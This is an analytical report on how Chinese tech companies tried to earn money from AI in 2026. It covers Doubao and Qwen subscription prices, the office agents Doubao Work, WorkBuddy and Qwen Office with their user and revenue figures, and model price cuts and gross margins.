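In a March 2026 survey by the Tencent Research Institute, only 9.8% of Chinese AI users had ever paid for an AI service, DoNews reports. The share paying in any given month must be lower. According to 虎嗅, the average user would pay 48.3 yuan ($7) a month, which is less than the price of Doubao's cheapest monthly plan.

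Few of ChatGPT's users pay either, but those who do pay more than paying users in China. Chinese companies also have to compete with each other's free chatbots, and a user who leaves Doubao for Qwen loses little more than some old conversations.

Doubao's plan to charge seemed to drive users away quickly. Its prices appeared in Apple's app store on 4 May, seven weeks before anyone outside a test could subscribe. That month the app lost 6.1 million monthly users, or 1.8%, according to the tracking firm Aicpb, while Qwen gained more than 13 million (王, *别拿3.45亿当底气*, 2026). Alibaba and Baidu promised to keep their chatbots free, and Tencent said it had no plans to charge for Yuanbao. Aicpb's founder, Li Bangzhu, told the South China Morning Post that free AI was far from over in China and that ByteDance might have moved too early. 鞭牛士's *第三方数据显示豆包推出付费计划后月活减少610万* (2026) notes that Alibaba owns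 both Qwen and that newspaper.

The loss in May is weaker evidence than it looks that the talk of charging hurt Doubao. 新浪财经 reports that QuestMobile's June count was 382 million, 13.8 million higher than in May. That puts May at about 368 million, well above QuestMobile's 345 million for March. Doubao could still have slipped a little between April and May, but going by these numbers, the talk of charging did no lasting harm.

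Online polls are no better as a guide. In one poll on the social network Weibo, 88,000 of 91,000 votes were against paying, according to 虎嗅. DoNews describes a similar-sized poll in which 43% said they would stop using Doubao if it charged. These may be the same poll, with the other opponents planning to stay on the free version. Anyone could vote, and annoyed people had more reason to.

Free users are more expensive to serve on a chatbot than on a video app. Douyin can show a video to one more person for almost no money and sell an advertisement beside it. A chatbot has to compute each answer afresh, so its costs rise with use. Yicai argued in an article republished by 凤凰网 that advertising is also harder to fit into a chatbot, because a chatbot often handles a whole task and an advertisement in the middle spoils it.

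Tencent has published the clearest figures on what its new AI products cost. Its adjusted operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was 75.6 billion yuan, up 9% from a year earlier. Without the new AI products, it would have grown by 17%, according to KrASIA's *Tencent is putting AI into everything, but when will it pay off*. The difference was 8.8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in three months, nearly nine times the budget for Yuanbao's cash giveaway, so Tencent spent much more on building and running AI than on handouts. The 8.8 billion also includes Tencent's models, a coding assistant and its office agents, so Yuanbao's share is unknown.

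Alibaba's cash flow also deteriorated. It had an outflow of 17.3 billion yuan in the same quarter, compared with an inflow of 3.7 billion a year earlier. The company's stated reasons included the cost of winning Qwen users, fast delivery from shops and spending on cloud infrastructure, 新浪财经 reports. Alibaba did not say how much each contributed.

### The first prices

ByteDance began charging for the professional version of Doubao on 24 June, and Alibaba followed on 10 August with paid plans for Qwen's office assistant. Both kept a free version and charged for heavier use of the office features. The table gives prices in yuan, and the plan names are translations.

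| Plan | Monthly price | Yearly price | Allowance for office work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao Standard | 68 | 688 | At least 5 times the free version |
| Doubao Enhanced | 200 | 2,048 | 4 times Standard |
| Doubao Premium | 500 | 5,088 | 10 times Standard |
| Qwen Advanced | 19 | 200 | 2 times the free version |
| Qwen Elite | 49 | 568 | 5 times the free version |
| Qwen Flagship | 128 | 1,499 | 20 times the free version |

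Doubao subscribers get a stronger model as well as a larger allowance. They get Doubao 2.1 Pro, while free users get the lighter 2.1 Turbo and only basic office tasks, according to 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026). The paid version can operate the user's own computer, work through websites, run scheduled tasks and produce office documents. University students can get the Standard plan for 38 yuan a month for up to six months. ByteDance promised that the free version would keep all its features and continue to improve.

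凤凰网 published interviews with some of Doubao's first paying subscribers. A blogger on the Standard plan used it to collect and analyse competitors' articles. The paid version was several times faster than the free one and made no mistakes that she noticed, but a few spreadsheets used up her allowance and she had to wait hours for more. A chemistry teacher liked the virtual experiments it designed for his lessons but still found 68 yuan a month expensive. An online seller who also reviews new products paid 200 yuan without complaint, because she estimated that Doubao earned her at least 2,000 yuan extra a month. A reporter chose these three people, so they may not be typical, but it makes sense that the seller minded the price least, since she could measure her gain in money.

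By mid-August ByteDance had not published how many people subscribed, how many renewed or how much they paid, according to 新浪财经. People close to Doubao had said that the share of paying users would not be a main target in 2026. Morgan Stanley estimated that subscriptions could bring in between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year, assuming that Doubao would have 345 to 525 million users and that 0.3% to 3% of them would pay. The range is wide mostly because the share who would pay was so uncertain. Both ends work out to about $97 per subscriber a year, close to the price of the cheapest yearly plan.

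TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen App Introduces Paid Office Assistant Plans Up to RMB1,499* (2026) reported Alibaba's prices, which are about a quarter of ByteDance's. It is hard to say whether Qwen is better value, since each company measures its allowances against its own free version. Alibaba also sells video credits separately. Users get 10 free a day and can buy more, from 26 yuan for 10 to 968 yuan for 500.

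Alibaba had promised to keep Qwen free, but less than seven weeks after Doubao began charging, it started charging people who wanted more than the basic service. 新浪财经 calculates that if 1% of Qwen's monthly users bought the cheapest plan, Alibaba would take in about 380 million yuan a year. At that rate, it would need almost eight years to recover the 3 billion yuan it spent over the holiday, not counting computing costs.

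Baidu tried something similar in November 2023, when it began charging 59.9 yuan a month for a professional version of its chatbot, with its best model and more advanced image generation. It withdrew that version in April 2025. A better model was evidently not enough to sustain a subscription business. ByteDance and Alibaba have chosen to charge for help with office work instead, where some people can justify the fee by the time they save or the income they earn.

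### Why businesses look like better customers

Anthropic was an encouraging example of how a company can earn a great deal from AI without having the most popular chatbot. In May its Claude app had 36 million monthly users, compared with 988 million for ChatGPT, according to Aicpb figures in the 凤凰网 article. Yet Anthropic was earning nearly twice as much as OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's customers reach Claude through other software and are not counted as app users, so dividing its revenue by its app users would be misleading.

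ByteDance's leaders seem to have studied this case closely. According to DoNews, senior executives visited Anthropic in the spring, and ByteDance soon began moving AI resources from consumer apps such as Doubao towards business customers. By then, Seedance had shown that businesses would pay large sums for AI that replaced something more expensive.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on the company's second-quarter results call that people who tried its office agent, WorkBuddy, tended to keep using it and were very willing to pay, *Caijing* reports. An office agent costs more to run than a chat because it uses far more computing, but an employer can compare its price with the hours of work it saves.

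None of the three companies has given up on consumers. 虎嗅 describes ByteDance's plan as using the free app to attract people, subscriptions to find those who will pay, and Feishu's existing customers to get into offices. The paid Doubao plans fall between the consumer and business markets, because the blogger and the online seller are individuals who buy a tool for work. 虎嗅 sees these subscriptions mainly as practice for the business market, because they let ByteDance find out what an agent does well before it sells one to whole companies.

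### One office product each

The companies first had to simplify what they were selling. Each had let several teams build rival agents, a common practice in Chinese technology companies that insiders call horse racing. This is a reasonable way to explore a new market, but by the summer the agents were doing much the same things.

Alibaba had three AI products for office work. QoderWork carried out tasks on the user's own computer. Wukong connected to DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, and could use a company's organisation chart and access permissions. MuleRun ran long tasks in the cloud, so they continued after the user's computer was switched off. Chen Yusen, who became DingTalk's chief executive on 11 June, first combined the Wukong and MuleRun teams, and Alibaba added QoderWork in July. The result was Qwen Office, which is probably the same product as the QwenWork in Alibaba's financial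 results. Public testing began on 3 August, the day Alibaba released Qwen3.8, the model Qwen Office uses. According to DoNews, an Alibaba insider told Caixin that parallel attempts were unavoidable early on but that there was no longer any need to duplicate work.

WorkBuddy began as a side project by ten people who worked on a coding assistant. They built the prototype over a weekend in January, 2,000 Tencent employees tested it in February, and the company released it on 9 March. Three months later, it led the market. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, rarely missed a meeting about it, and the company quickly approved most of the team's requests for computing power and marketing money.

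Tencent's other agent, QClaw, lets people control their computers remotely. Caixin's *Tencent to Launch Hunyuan 3.0 in April, Build WeChat AI Agent* (2026) describes how users could reach it through a mini program in WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, and send files to and from their desktop. On 20 July Tencent moved QClaw's business and part of its team into the department that makes WorkBuddy. QClaw kept running as a separate app, although some reports treat the move as a merger of the two products. Tencent combined the people and the computing power but put off choosing between the products.

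ByteDance went furthest, since it also broke up the unit that made its office software. Doubao Work followed on 25 August. Among smaller rivals, Moonshot already had Kimi Work, and the delivery company Meituan had released an agent called CatPaw in late July, by which time its 90,000 employees were using it.

Of the three giants, Tencent has by far the widest reach, with 1.4 billion people using WeChat every month, according to *Tencent*, a short TIME profile (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Almost any office worker in China can therefore find a Tencent agent without installing much. But most WeChat accounts belong to individuals, and an employer can't hand their private chats over to an agent as company records. WeCom, Tencent's workplace version of WeChat, is better suited to agents.

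Alibaba and ByteDance can reach fewer people than Tencent, but their workplace apps, DingTalk and Feishu, already hold customers' files and permissions, and someone at each customer company is responsible for the account. Feishu's customers are also used to paying. Evidence from June suggests that Tencent started from a better position to get individuals to try an agent. That position may not be better for selling to their employers, who will want to know which files the agent can open.

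DoNews reports that people in the industry think the contest will be decided within 6 to 12 months, because a company that has built its procedures around one agent will not want to switch. That may overstate how much an agent locks in its customers. ByteDance's agent can connect to Alibaba's office app, DingTalk, as well as to Feishu, so a company could keep DingTalk and still buy its agent from ByteDance.

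### Will Chinese companies pay?

Chinese businesses have long been reluctant to buy software by subscription. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at AInnovation, which sells AI to businesses, told Yicai that this makes agents harder to sell in China than in America, where companies already subscribe to a great deal of software and an agent can take over from the employee who operates it. Zhang added that companies buy technology to cut costs, and that an agent can do that only if it fits a firm's procedures, which takes industry knowledge and a good deal of customisation. AInnovation sells that sort of work, so he has some interest in saying this, but Lv is similarly cautious about whether the new office products will sell.

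Chinese organisations evidently do pay for technology, though many prefer a project they own to a subscription. Feishu's subscriptions were growing fast before the merger, while Zhipu earned most of its 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' own machines. A standard agent sold by the month suits Feishu's customers much better than Zhipu's.

Even if companies pay, the market may be modest. CSC Financial, a Chinese brokerage, expects general office agents to bring in about 39 billion yuan ($5.7 billion) a year in China once the market matures, in three to five years. Its cautious estimate is 14.5 billion yuan and its optimistic one is 92 billion, according to DoNews. The middle estimate covers all sellers, yet it is less than a fifth of what ByteDance alone reportedly plans to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026, though ByteDance will use that infrastructure for much more than office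 agents.

Optimists reply that companies will eventually pay for agents out of their wage budgets, which are far larger than their software budgets. An office app costs a few hundred yuan per employee a year, while the employee may cost several hundred thousand. So far, prices do not reflect this. Doubao's most expensive individual plan costs 500 yuan a month. According to reports in 2025, OpenAI would charge $2,000 to $20,000 a month for specialised agents, but no such product followed. To charge anything like a salary, a seller would also have to settle who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and large companies are unlikely to give agents important work until then.

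Competition could also keep prices low. Alibaba undercut Doubao's plans by about three-quarters within seven weeks, and all three giants can afford to sell office agents at a loss for some time. They have won many users before without earning much from them. Semafor wrote at the end of July that China's AI companies were still struggling to make a profit and that investors had been selling their shares. KrASIA's *Tencent's AI push gets harder to price after muted first quarter* said that Tencent could afford its AI spending but had yet to show when it would pay off. WorkBuddy's popularity since then is good news for Tencent, but Doubao was also popular without earning much.

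## How has Doubao Work done since the merger?

By 18 November, after 85 days on the market, Doubao Work, the office agent that came out of the merger, had more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan a year (just under $300 million) in revenue from companies. Tencent's WorkBuddy had more users and probably more revenue, though the two companies measured revenue differently. Much of ByteDance's 2 billion yuan probably came from companies that already paid for Feishu. There is little evidence so far on whether either agent gets office work done faster or better.

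### Preparing a sales report

A manager who has to write a monthly sales report, for example, can sign in to Doubao Work with her Feishu account or open it from the button at the bottom of Feishu. She asks for a report on November's sales, with slides for Monday's meeting. The agent searches the company's Feishu for the sales table, the notes of the last review meeting, and the group chat where a colleague explained why a large order was late.

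The agent then splits the job into steps. It can give these to several agents that run at the same time, according to 智东西's *飞书8.0全面拥抱Agent，豆包工作伙伴发布，字节持续猛攻企业Agent* (2026), so one might total the figures by region while another drafts the slides. If some of the numbers are in a program outside Feishu, the agent can open that program and copy them with the manager's permission. 北京商报's *“豆包工作”上场* (2026) adds that a long job can run on a cloud computer, a remote machine that keeps working after she switches off her own.

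DoNews reports that on a Windows computer, the agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off desktop of its own. The manager can do something else on her normal desktop, watch the agent, pause it, take over or undo a step.

She gets back a draft and can ask Doubao Work to change one chart or paragraph without redoing the rest. It stores her corrections so that next month's slides start closer to what she wants. She then shares the report in Feishu, where her colleagues can comment on it and the agent can find it again.

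### What the agent may see

ByteDance limits the agent to what its user may see in Feishu. It also says it keeps personal and company data completely separate and does not train its models on company data. Managers can cap how many tokens each department or person uses. They can also see what the agent cost and what it did, according to 界面新闻's *飞书与豆包工作首次协同亮相，字节加码AI办公* (2026).

These are ByteDance's own descriptions, and the coverage mentions no outside audit. How well inherited permissions protect files also depends on how carefully the firm using the agent set them. If it has left old contracts open to all its staff, an agent that searches everything will find them far more easily than a person would.

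### Feishu 8.0

ByteDance presented Feishu 8.0 on 15 September, three weeks after Doubao Work came out. The new version's main purpose was to let agents use Feishu almost as fully as people do. Several agents can work together in one group chat, and an agent can open beside a document to edit it or answer questions about it.

Most of the technical work went into the text commands that agents use to control Feishu. These covered 767 functions, up from 247 in March. ByteDance also said that the commands' success rate had risen from 78% to 95% and that they ran 39% faster.

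The higher success rate may matter more than the number of functions, because an office task usually takes many commands. If a task needs ten commands and each works 78% of the time, an agent that never retries completes the task only about 8% of the time. If each command works 95% of the time, the agent completes the task about 60% of the time. Real agents retry, so both figures are too low, but the improvement should still be large. It also applies to other companies' agents, since Feishu is open to them.

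Doubao Work seems to have had a weak start. 智东西 reports that at the September event its product head, Tong Yao, begged the audience to give it another chance and promised that the new version would feel very different. Her team must have heard complaints about the first version, which was only three weeks old. The new one was supposed to make better slides, spreadsheets, web pages and videos.

In November ByteDance added ready-made workspaces for 21 professional uses, including finance, medicine and education, and a way to import old conversations from ChatGPT and Claude Code, according to 凤凰网. It also let users choose models from other Chinese developers.

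### An agent in the staff directory

At the same event, ByteDance introduced Doubao Work Partner, an agent that belongs to a team instead of one employee. On 3 December it renamed the agent Doubao Work AI Colleague and opened it to all of Feishu's business customers, with a 14-day trial allowance. About a thousand companies had tried it by then, according to Zhang (2026) in *入职要老板审批，上班是个「e 人」，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了*.

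Setting up an agent is much like registering a new employee. Someone gives it a name and a picture, assigns it to a department and a line manager, and chooses which colleagues it may work with. After an administrator approves it, the agent appears in the company's directory. It has its own account, so it doesn't disappear when an employee leaves. It also has a memory that the whole team shares, so if one person teaches it how the company formats its reports, it will use that format for everyone else. Administrators can read and correct that memory.

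The nearest American product is Claude Tag, a shared agent from Anthropic that works in Slack. 爱范儿's *豆包工作和飞书，把中国第一个团队Agent拉进了工作群* (2026) called ByteDance's agent the first of its kind in China. The outlet's reporters had early access and noticed first that they no longer had to explain each task's background.

Zhang says the same newsroom later made the agent its project coordinator. The reporters added it to the group chats of the editors, the video team and others. When an editor shared a news story, the agent could look for related material, check whether the team had discussed something similar, and enter the idea in the table of planned articles. During a meeting, it could look up which articles were unfinished and message a colleague who wasn't there. The newsroom also connected the agent to its internal website, so staff could ask it in a group chat to turn data into a web page and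 publish the page.

Zhang says in the headline that the newsroom can no longer do without it. But the article does not say how long any of these jobs took before and after, or how often someone had to correct the agent.

A shared agent makes permissions harder to manage. 华商韬略's *上班了！认识下新同事* (2026) says that the agent's permissions always match those of the person using it. That rule is sensible for a single request, but an agent that takes part in several group chats and remembers them could still repeat in one what it learned in another. When the agent uses business software outside Feishu, the company can choose whether it acts with the relevant employee's permissions or through a shared service account. With a shared account, junior employees might be able to use the agent to do things the software would not let them do themselves, unless the company adds its own limits.

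### Where the 2 billion yuan came from

On 18 November, ByteDance published a poster with two figures for Doubao Work and little explanation. 李 (2026), in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*, reports them as more than 8 million daily active users and more than 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers. The revenue figure is a yearly rate, not money Doubao Work had already earned.

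Most of the daily users probably don't pay. Eight million is only about 4% of the more than 200 million people said to use the Doubao app every day, so ByteDance would have needed to persuade only a small share of them to try an office version. Others will have opened it from the button in Feishu. It is unclear whether the count includes ByteDance's own staff of more than 100,000, or users who moved from the older agents that the company merged into Doubao Work.

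Doubao Work's revenue is more surprising. It reached 2 billion yuan in under three months, while Feishu's subscriptions took about six years from its global release to pass 3 billion yuan a year, in 2025. If every customer paid 688 yuan, the yearly price of the cheapest individual plan, 2 billion yuan would mean 2.9 million paid seats. ByteDance has not said how many seats it sold or at what price, and large customers may well pay more per seat for heavier use.

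Yicai says Feishu's customers helped bring in the revenue, which is almost certainly right. A company already on Feishu needs no new accounts and has its files in place, and the salespeople who manage its subscription now sell Doubao Work too. Feishu's customers include nine of China's ten most valuable listed carmakers of 2025, according to 界面新闻, and companies of that size can sign large contracts quickly.

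It is harder to tell how much of the 2 billion is new revenue. Most of Feishu's new customers were already buying its AI products before Doubao Work existed. If ByteDance moved those contracts under the new name, or counted a customer's whole Feishu subscription once it added the agent, part of that total is revenue Feishu was already earning. Most of it probably comes from companies that already used Feishu, and an unknown part probably predates August. Comparing the combined revenue of Feishu and Doubao Work in June and November would show how much the agent added.

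Some of the "recurring" revenue may also vary from month to month. The research firm iiMedia found that about half of the companies paying for office agents have a basic subscription plus charges for extra use, Yicai reports. Those extra charges depend on how much employees use the agent each month.

### Seven days of WorkBuddy sales

On the same day, Tencent reported in its third-quarter results that more than 10 million people a day use its WorkBuddy agent and that together they consume over 100 trillion tokens. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on the call that WorkBuddy's revenue had passed $500 million a year, twice that of the company's video-meeting service, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026).

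Tencent got the $500 million by multiplying the latest seven days of sales, $9.615 million (about 65 million yuan), by 52. The annualised figure is about 3.4 billion yuan.

A week is too short a period for estimating annual revenue because one unusual event can distort it. Tencent released a new model, Hy4, on 4 November, and so many WorkBuddy users reached their limits on the first day that the company expanded capacity tenfold, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). A cheaper version, Hy4 flash, followed on 16 November, two days before the call. If the launches raised that week's sales 20% above normal, a normal week would give about $417 million a year. However, WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue, and if it kept growing at anything like that pace, $500 million was soon too low.

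Sales of this kind are also less predictable than subscriptions. WorkBuddy has a free version, and heavy users buy more tokens when they run out. 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026) mentions users who spend 40,000 yuan ($6,000) a month this way, but those users may spend nothing the next month.

量子位's *腾讯AI赛马* (2026) gives the figure as gross revenue, which probably means revenue before Tencent pays others for their part in it. For example, independent developers earn money when WorkBuddy uses skills they have written, and Lau said WorkBuddy was the largest buyer of nearly all of China's open models.

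The table sets the published figures side by side, with what there is on Alibaba's Qwen Office.

| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy | Qwen Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open to the public since | 25 August | 9 March | 3 August |
| Daily users | Over 8 million | Over 10 million | No figure |
| Revenue, yearly pace | Over 2 billion yuan | About 3.4 billion yuan | No figure |
| What the revenue covers | Business subscriptions | One week's sales to all customers | No figure |
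| Tokens per day | No figure | Over 100 trillion | No figure |

WorkBuddy therefore had at least a small lead in users, but it had been on the market about three times as long. Its lead in revenue is less certain than it looks, because Tencent's figure includes individuals who pay for the agent themselves and ByteDance's does not. But Tencent had no large base of paying office customers whose existing contracts it could count, so a larger share of its revenue than of ByteDance's is probably new.

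The token count works out to about 10 million per user per day. WorkBuddy's daily revenue comes to about 0.09 yuan per million tokens, less than a quarter of ByteDance's average across all its models in July, so most WorkBuddy tokens must be free or very cheap.

Tencent says it believes WorkBuddy is China's largest AI application by tokens used. (Yicai Global's report limits the claim to Tencent's own applications, but the announcement refers to the whole country.) This was the company's third measure in three quarters. It had ranked WorkBuddy first by daily users in the first quarter and by monthly interactions in the second, without giving a number of users, as 卫夕指北 (2026) pointed out in *WorkBuddy存在感极强* in August. Token use is the most flattering of the three measures for an agent. It is also easy to increase by making tokens cheaper. For example, on its first day in WorkBuddy, Hy4 flash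 handled ten times as much use as an earlier Hy4 model had on its own first day.

### What outside counts add

The research firm Analysys counted just over 60 million visits to 17 Chinese desktop office agents in June, before Doubao Work and Qwen Office existed. WorkBuddy had 20.97 million visits, about a third of the total and more than the next two agents combined.

董 reports that another tracker, Aicpb, put WorkBuddy's monthly users at 11.15 million in July. By early November, Tencent claimed nearly that many daily users. WorkBuddy must have grown very fast in between, even if Tencent counts some users that Aicpb misses, such as those who reach the agent by phone. The launch of Doubao Work in August evidently did not stop that growth.

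Analysys later surveyed 1,200 people who use office agents. Yicai reports that 55% had used WorkBuddy in the previous three months and that Qwen Office and Doubao Work were close behind, but it does not give percentages for those two. Among people who mainly used WorkBuddy, 92% used it often; the figure for Qwen Office was 88%. That four-point gap could easily be chance, because the 1,200 people were divided among several products.

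The survey is the best evidence that Qwen Office is a serious competitor, since Alibaba hasn't published user numbers or revenue for it. Many people also seem to use more than one agent, because three products have shares near 55%, which add up to well over 100%. Daily user counts are therefore a poor guide to which one companies will eventually pay for.

### Does the work get done?

The first yearly business contracts for Doubao Work come up for renewal in August 2027, so nobody can know yet how many companies will think it worth the money. Tencent has given slightly more information about WorkBuddy. Early in the year it said that over 60% of active users and over 80% of paying users stayed, but the figures were reported without a time period. In October the head of its cloud business, Tang Daosheng, called retention "very good" without giving a number, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯汤道生：开放伙伴和开发者数量超5万家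 用户留存使用时长等指标表现“非常好”* (2026).

The only independent test relevant to Doubao Work had discouraging results. SaaS-Bench gave AI models 106 business tasks, each of which required several applications. Doubao 2.1 Pro, ByteDance's main model, fully completed two of them (1.9%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did no better, and the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, completed four. The models often managed single steps, and Opus 4.7 passed 43.9% of the checkpoints, but one mistake was enough to fail a task.

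The test measured the models, not Doubao Work itself. The agent should do better inside Feishu, where it has commands made for it and doesn't have to navigate unfamiliar software. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since the test. But Doubao 2.1 Pro was still one of the two ByteDance models available in Doubao Work in November. For now, the sales manager should check the figures in her report.

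Customer accounts are more favourable, though nearly all come from the sellers or from companies working with them. Zhang reports that the dairy company Adopt A Cow uses four of ByteDance's team agents in its supply chain. One forecasts milk shortages, another follows production, and the other two handle shipments and orders. When a production line breaks down, an agent reads the message in the group chat, updates the records, works out which regions will run short, and sends a plan to the people responsible. Employees used to pass on the news and redo the calculations themselves. Zhang does not say how much time this saves or how often the plans are right.

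Tencent has similar stories, some with numbers. *汤道生没下结论，但WorkBuddy已经站到了“C位”* (李, 2026) reports that 70% of the staff at the online publisher China Literature use WorkBuddy together with WeCom, but the publisher has close ties to Tencent. The most precise story is about a steamed-bun seller in Changsha who used to spend half an hour copying orders by hand from a group chat. WorkBuddy now sorts them for him. Tencent's head of cloud technology said that the seller and the agent do what used to take three people, and that sales had risen from 300 buns a day to 800. The agent surely saved him the copying, and it also designed his menus and posters, but the extra customers may have come for other reasons.

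Tencent says WorkBuddy's business edition covers half of China's 500 largest companies, according to IT168's *腾讯WorkBuddy覆盖50%中国企业500强，完成90亿次任务请求* (2026). This figure is equally hard to interpret, because a company could be counted even if only one department is trying the product.

Even when an agent helps individual employees, their employer may not gain much. Zhu Xiaojing, who runs Walmart's business in China, said at Feishu's own conference in September that employees had become more efficient but the organisation as a whole had not, because the company had not redesigned how work passes from one person to the next. If the sales manager finishes her report on Thursday instead of Friday, but her colleagues still don't discuss it until Monday, the company saves some of her time but doesn't make any decisions sooner.

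## What have falling model prices done to ByteDance's margins?

ByteDance has not published a profit margin for Volcano Engine or for its models, so outsiders can only estimate the effect. Its margin on selling model access appears to have risen in 2026, even though many Chinese AI prices fell. ByteDance's newest text models cost more than its older ones did. The video model Seedance, which brings in more than half of Volcano Engine's revenue from model access, reportedly has a gross margin of 70%.

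Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. For an AI model, that cost is mostly chips and electricity. It excludes the cost of training the model and paying the people who build and sell it.

### From the 2024 price war to the increases of early 2026

In May 2024, ByteDance began selling its main Doubao model to businesses at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens, which it said was 99.3% below the industry's usual price. DeepSeek had already started cutting prices that month. Within a week of ByteDance's launch, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two smaller models free.

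Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai, has since said that prices fell in 2024 because models "were only worth that much at the time", Cheng reports in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*. His explanation leaves out that Volcano Engine was a latecomer to the cloud market and that low prices were an obvious way to win customers from larger rivals.

Prices fell again in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. 张 and 邓 (2026), in *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了*, describe the result as a buyer's market, in which customers took the cheapest good model and sellers had almost no bargaining power. A Volcano Engine employee told them that the company had few models to sell that year and competed on value for money.

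Some model prices rose in early 2026. Models had become good enough at programming and long tasks for companies to use them in daily work, and sellers ran short of computing power. Zhipu raised the price of its GLM models three times because it could not meet demand, according to the 36Kr journalist who interviewed Tan in June. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) also describes price increases before the cuts that began in late May.

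### Was there a price war in 2026?

Most reports of the 2026 cuts give percentages instead of prices. The main sources are Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) by CTB with Zhou Zhou, adapted from LatePost. ByteDance's text prices come from 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026), and DeepSeek's August change comes from Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). In the table, "repeated input" means recently processed text, which sellers charge less for.

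| Date in 2026 | Seller and model | Change | Yuan per million tokens | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By June | Zhipu, GLM | Three increases | No figure | Cheng |
| 5 March | ByteDance, Seedance 2.0 (video) | First published price | 46 | DoNews |
| Late May | DeepSeek, V4-Pro | Cut by 75% | 0.025 for repeated input | Global Times |
| May | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.5 | Cut by up to 99% | No figure | CTB with Zhou Zhou |
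| June | Tencent, Hy-MT2-Pro | Cut by nearly 70% | No figure | Jiang |
| June | Tencent, selling DeepSeek V4 | Cut by up to 97.5% | No figure | CTB with Zhou Zhou |
| June | Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | Half price during a sale | No figure | Jiang |
| Mid-June | ByteDance, Seedance 2.0 Mini (video) | New, at half the standard price | 23 | Jiang |
| 23 June | ByteDance, Doubao 2.1 Pro | New model | 6 input, 30 output, 1.2 repeated input | 凤凰网科技 |
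| 23 June | ByteDance, Doubao 2.1 Turbo | New, at half the Pro price | 3 input, 15 output | 凤凰网科技 |
| 13 August | DeepSeek, V4 | Off-peak price set at half the peak price | No figure | Xinhua |
| September | DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash | New, with cheaper output and repeated input | No figure | CTB with Zhou Zhou |

The percentages are hard to compare because each seller measures from its own old price. The largest cuts may also apply to only one kind of token. Jiang writes that Xiaomi made its model 99% cheaper, but CTB with Zhou Zhou gives 99% as the maximum reduction. DeepSeek's August price change is a discount for customers who can run their work at night, but it may have been an increase for those who need answers during office hours.

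ByteDance's text prices rose instead. Doubao 2.1 Pro's input price is 7.5 times that of the main Doubao model in May 2024. Doubao 2.1 Turbo, the lighter version, costs 20 times as much for input and ten times as much for output as the fast, cheap Doubao model of summer 2025. The new models are much more capable, and ByteDance may still sell cheaper ones, so customers are not simply paying more for the same thing. But a company losing a price war would struggle to introduce new models at such prices.

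"Price war" fairly describes what happened to general text models in May and June, and to the introductory offers that sellers used to attract programmers. ByteDance made such offers too. From 8 June to 27 August, its 40-yuan monthly plan for coding and agents cost 9.9 yuan a month for the first two months, and its 200-yuan plan cost 49.9 yuan, according to DoNews' *火山引擎推Agent/Coding Plan限时2.5折优惠*, an automatically generated news brief. A customer who left the smaller plan after two months would have paid 19.8 yuan instead of the usual 80.

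虎嗅 describes a market split in two, with general models getting cheaper while models for difficult work cost more, because business customers care less about their price. Doubao 2.1 Pro is ByteDance's attempt to sell in the more expensive half, though it is expensive only by Chinese standards. ByteDance says it costs nearly 80% less to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

American companies cut prices as well. In August, OpenAI announced cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes these changes to Chinese competition, but Xinhua reports an industry view that OpenAI was using its size to squeeze competitors that rent their computing power and are not yet profitable. ByteDance is less exposed to such pressure than a start-up because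 it owns most of the chips it uses. OpenAI also does not offer its models in mainland China, so its cuts matter to ByteDance mainly abroad.

### How a price cut changes a margin

Suppose a model service sells for 100 yuan and costs 60 yuan to run. The seller keeps 40 yuan, a gross margin of 40%. If it cuts the price by 30% and its costs stay the same, it keeps 10 yuan out of 70, a margin of 14%. It would then have to sell four times as much to earn the same gross profit.

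Fourfold growth is quite possible. Tan told 36Kr that the market for model access was still growing five- to tenfold a year. But much of that growth would have happened without a price cut, and a cut pays for itself only through the extra sales it causes. Selling four times as much also takes roughly four times the computing power, so a company short of chips, as Zhipu was, does better to raise its prices.

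Margins can stay the same or rise despite large price cuts if running the models also gets cheaper. A technician at a Beijing AI company told Global Times that DeepSeek's V4 models need only 27% of the computing power of the previous generation. If the invented service's running cost fell by the same proportion, from 60 yuan to about 16, its margin at a price of 70 yuan would be 77%, far higher than before the price cut.

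But competitors make similar savings and may pass them on. If they pushed the price down to 27 yuan, the margin would return to 40%, but the seller would keep only 11 yuan on each sale. It would still need nearly four times its old volume to earn the same gross profit, so earnings can fall sharply even when the margin is steady.

Agents complicate the calculation because they reread the same material. Suppose an agent works on a 10,000-token contract in 20 steps and sends the whole contract to the model at each step. It uses 200,000 input tokens, compared with 10,000 for a chatbot that answers one question about the contract. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens for the first reading and 1.2 yuan for the 19 repeats, so the agent's input costs about 0.29 yuan instead of 1.20 yuan at the full price. The discount saves the customer about three-quarters of the input cost, but the agent's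 input still costs almost five times as much as the chatbot's.

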